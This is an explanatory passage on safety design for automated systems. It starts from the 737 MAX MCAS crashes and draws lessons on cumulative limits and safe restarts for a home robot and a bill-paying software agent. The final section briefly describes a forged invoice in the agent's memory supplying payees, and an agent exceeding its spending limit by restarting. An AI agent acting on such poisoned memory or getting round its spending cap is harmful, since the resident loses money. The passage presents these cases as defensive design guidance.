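The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

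FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, explains how MCAS could act repeatedly:

1. A faulty sensor reported a high angle of attack. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so nothing contradicted the reading.
2. MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever position it was already in.
3. The pilots pressed a switch to move it back.
4. When they let go of the switch, MCAS reset itself.
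5. Five seconds later, if the reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

Each activation had a limit, but the number of activations didn't. If each one moves the stabiliser by *a* degrees, and the pilots move it back by *c*<sub>*i*</sub> degrees after activation *i*, then after *n* activations it is out of place by

*n*·*a* − (*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>*n*</sub>)

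For example, if *a* is 2.5 degrees and the pilots undo a hypothetical 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser is 4 degrees from where it started after four activations. A lower limit on *a* would only have slowed this down. The pilots could also make things worse by correcting in short bursts, because MCAS could act again after each one.

During development, Boeing had also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, found that the limit had risen from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, much more than the original safety assessment specified (reported in Anchorage Daily News, 2019). Findings on AirInsight add that repeated activations could drive the stabiliser to its maximum deflection if the pilots didn't correct it enough, and that nobody had evaluated the combined effects on the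 flight deck.

Boeing's analysis depended on the pilots overriding the automation in time. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the company followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. After the crashes, the FAA required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

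The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once each time they report a high angle of attack. It can't act again until the angle is low again. It also limits the stabiliser's final position. The FAA's directive, quoted in Aviation Today (2020), requires that pilots still be able to control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone.

The Indonesian report also blamed Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and the company that supplied a component. A limit on the total would probably have left the pilots with enough control to cope with a badly calibrated sensor, though it wouldn't have corrected the sensor.

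### Limits on the total

The home robot's bumper reflex has the same weakness as the original MCAS. It is allowed to move the robot back up to 5 cm after each contact, so ten contacts in a row could move it half a metre, into somebody standing behind it. Designers can limit the reflex in several ways.

| What the limit applies to | Example | How the robot could still go too far |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 5 cm per retreat | Ten retreats add up to 50 cm |
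| Actions per event | One retreat per contact | A flickering sensor reports one contact as ten |
| A period of time | 10 cm a minute | It moves 6 m in an hour |
| The resulting position | Never more than 5 cm behind the point of first contact | The robot measures its position wrongly |

A limit on the resulting position is usually the best choice, because it holds however many times the reflex acts. It also applies to movements that other loops have made. With a 5 cm limit, if the planner has already backed the robot up by 3 cm, the reflex can add only 2 cm.

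The designer still has to decide when a new event begins. If the program sets a new "point of first contact" after every retreat, the 5 cm limit again applies to each retreat separately. The program should set a new point only when there is evidence that the contact is over, for instance after the bumper has been clear for ten seconds and the robot has driven away normally. The redesigned MCAS likewise waits for a low angle of attack before a new event can begin.

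A cumulative limit can also block a necessary action. If somebody's foot is still under the bumper after the robot has moved 5 cm, the reflex can't free the foot. The robot should then stay still and ask for help, because it doesn't know what is behind it.

### When a stopped loop may resume

The Cruise and Boeing cases suggest four conditions for resuming after a stop:

1. **Fresh sensing.** The robot takes new readings after the reset, and its next movement relies only on these. Ten minutes may have passed since the stop.
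2. **A valid plan.** The plan's assumptions still hold when the robot checks them against the new readings. Otherwise the planner starts again. The taxi's plan assumed that it wasn't yet in the outermost lane.
3. **A known cause.** The robot can identify what caused the stop and has evidence that it is gone. Losing sight of a person isn't such evidence, since the taxi lost sight of the woman when she was underneath it.
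4. **A named party.** Each kind of stop has a designated party who may reset it, and the reset must be deliberate. Letting go of a trim switch shouldn't count.

The rule that resetting an emergency stop must not itself start the robot makes sense for other stops too.

Who or what should release a stop depends on the kind of stop. If the robot pauses 40 times a day to let somebody pass, the resident shouldn't have to press a button each time, because she would soon press it without looking. The obstacle loop can release these stops itself once its sensors have tracked the person out of the way. TypeGo's robot similarly resumes its task after a reflex. Automatic releases also need a cumulative limit. After three in the same spot within a minute, the planner should look for the cause.

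After an emergency stop, only a person standing at the robot should reset it. If the robot has hit somebody, the person resetting it must check on them first.

Meeting these conditions takes time, and waiting can also cause harm, for example when a gripper has closed on somebody's wrist. The hand-operated release lever must therefore work without a reset.

### A pan of soup in mid-air

Suppose the arm is lifting a pan of soup off the stove when the resident's sleeve catches on the gripper. She presses the emergency stop. The arm sags 3 cm before its brakes close, and the gripper keeps holding the pan. She frees her sleeve and resets the stop ten minutes later.

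The arm can jerk at this point even if the planner does nothing. Many motor controllers add up their error over time to hold a steady weight. If the controller kept running during the stop, it would have added up the 3 cm error for 600 seconds, and the motors would push far too hard as soon as power returned. The controller must therefore clear this sum and set its target to the arm's current position. The motors should also take up the weight of the pan before the brakes open, or the arm will drop.

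The robot then measures its joints, its grip and the weight of the pan, and checks where the resident's hands are. The old plan was to put the pan on the counter, but she has since put a cake there, so the planner discards that plan and any steps still in its queue.

The cause is harder to establish, because pressing the button shows only that somebody wanted the robot to stop, not why. When the robot asks, the resident says that her sleeve was caught, and the camera shows that it is now free. If she can't explain, the cause remains unknown and the arm stays where it is. Her daughter might be able to help over the phone but shouldn't be able to reset the stop remotely, because she can't see whether the sleeve is still caught.

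Once the resident tells the robot to continue, the robot should move the soup slowly over a short distance to the nearest safe surface instead of finishing the original errand. The stove is nearest, but it is safe only when off. The emergency stop locks the arm but leaves the computer running, so the planner can switch off a networked stove while the arm is still locked. If the stop also shut down all the software, the burner would stay on under the soup.

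### Halfway through a set of payments

Suppose a software agent is paying eight bills for the resident. She sees an unfamiliar payee in her banking app and revokes the agent's access after it has sent five payment requests and received four confirmations. The next morning she wants the rest of the bills paid.

If an agent is stopped while paying the fifth in a set of bills, restarting the whole set could pay the first five twice, while continuing with the sixth could leave the fifth unpaid. A separate recovery program therefore compares the agent's log with the bank's records.

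| Bill | Agent's log | Bank's records | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Confirmed | Paid | Don't pay again; check the payees |
| 5 | Sent, no reply | Nothing yet | Ask the bank about this request by its unique number |
| 6 | Not sent | The resident paid it herself last night | Remove it from the set |
| 7 and 8 | Not sent | Unpaid | Check the payee, amount and balance, then ask her |

Fresh sensing is harder here than for the arm, because the bank's list of payments may be hours old. If bill 5 isn't on the list, that doesn't prove the bank rejected it. If the bank can't yet say what happened to the request, the recovery program should wait, unless the delay would cost more than a double payment. The delay might cost more if the bill is for insurance that lapses today, and the resident should decide whether to risk paying twice.

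If the agent had stopped for a routine update, bills 7 and 8 could go ahead once she agreed. But she stopped it because of an unfamiliar payee, so somebody has to find out where that name came from. If it came from a forged invoice in the agent's memory, the same forger may have supplied other account numbers in the set, including those for bills the agent has already paid.

Restarting the agent must not reset its spending limit. If the agent kept the running total for a limit of €500 per run, it could spend €2,000 by crashing and restarting three times. The payment program should therefore keep the total, and only the resident should be able to raise the limit.
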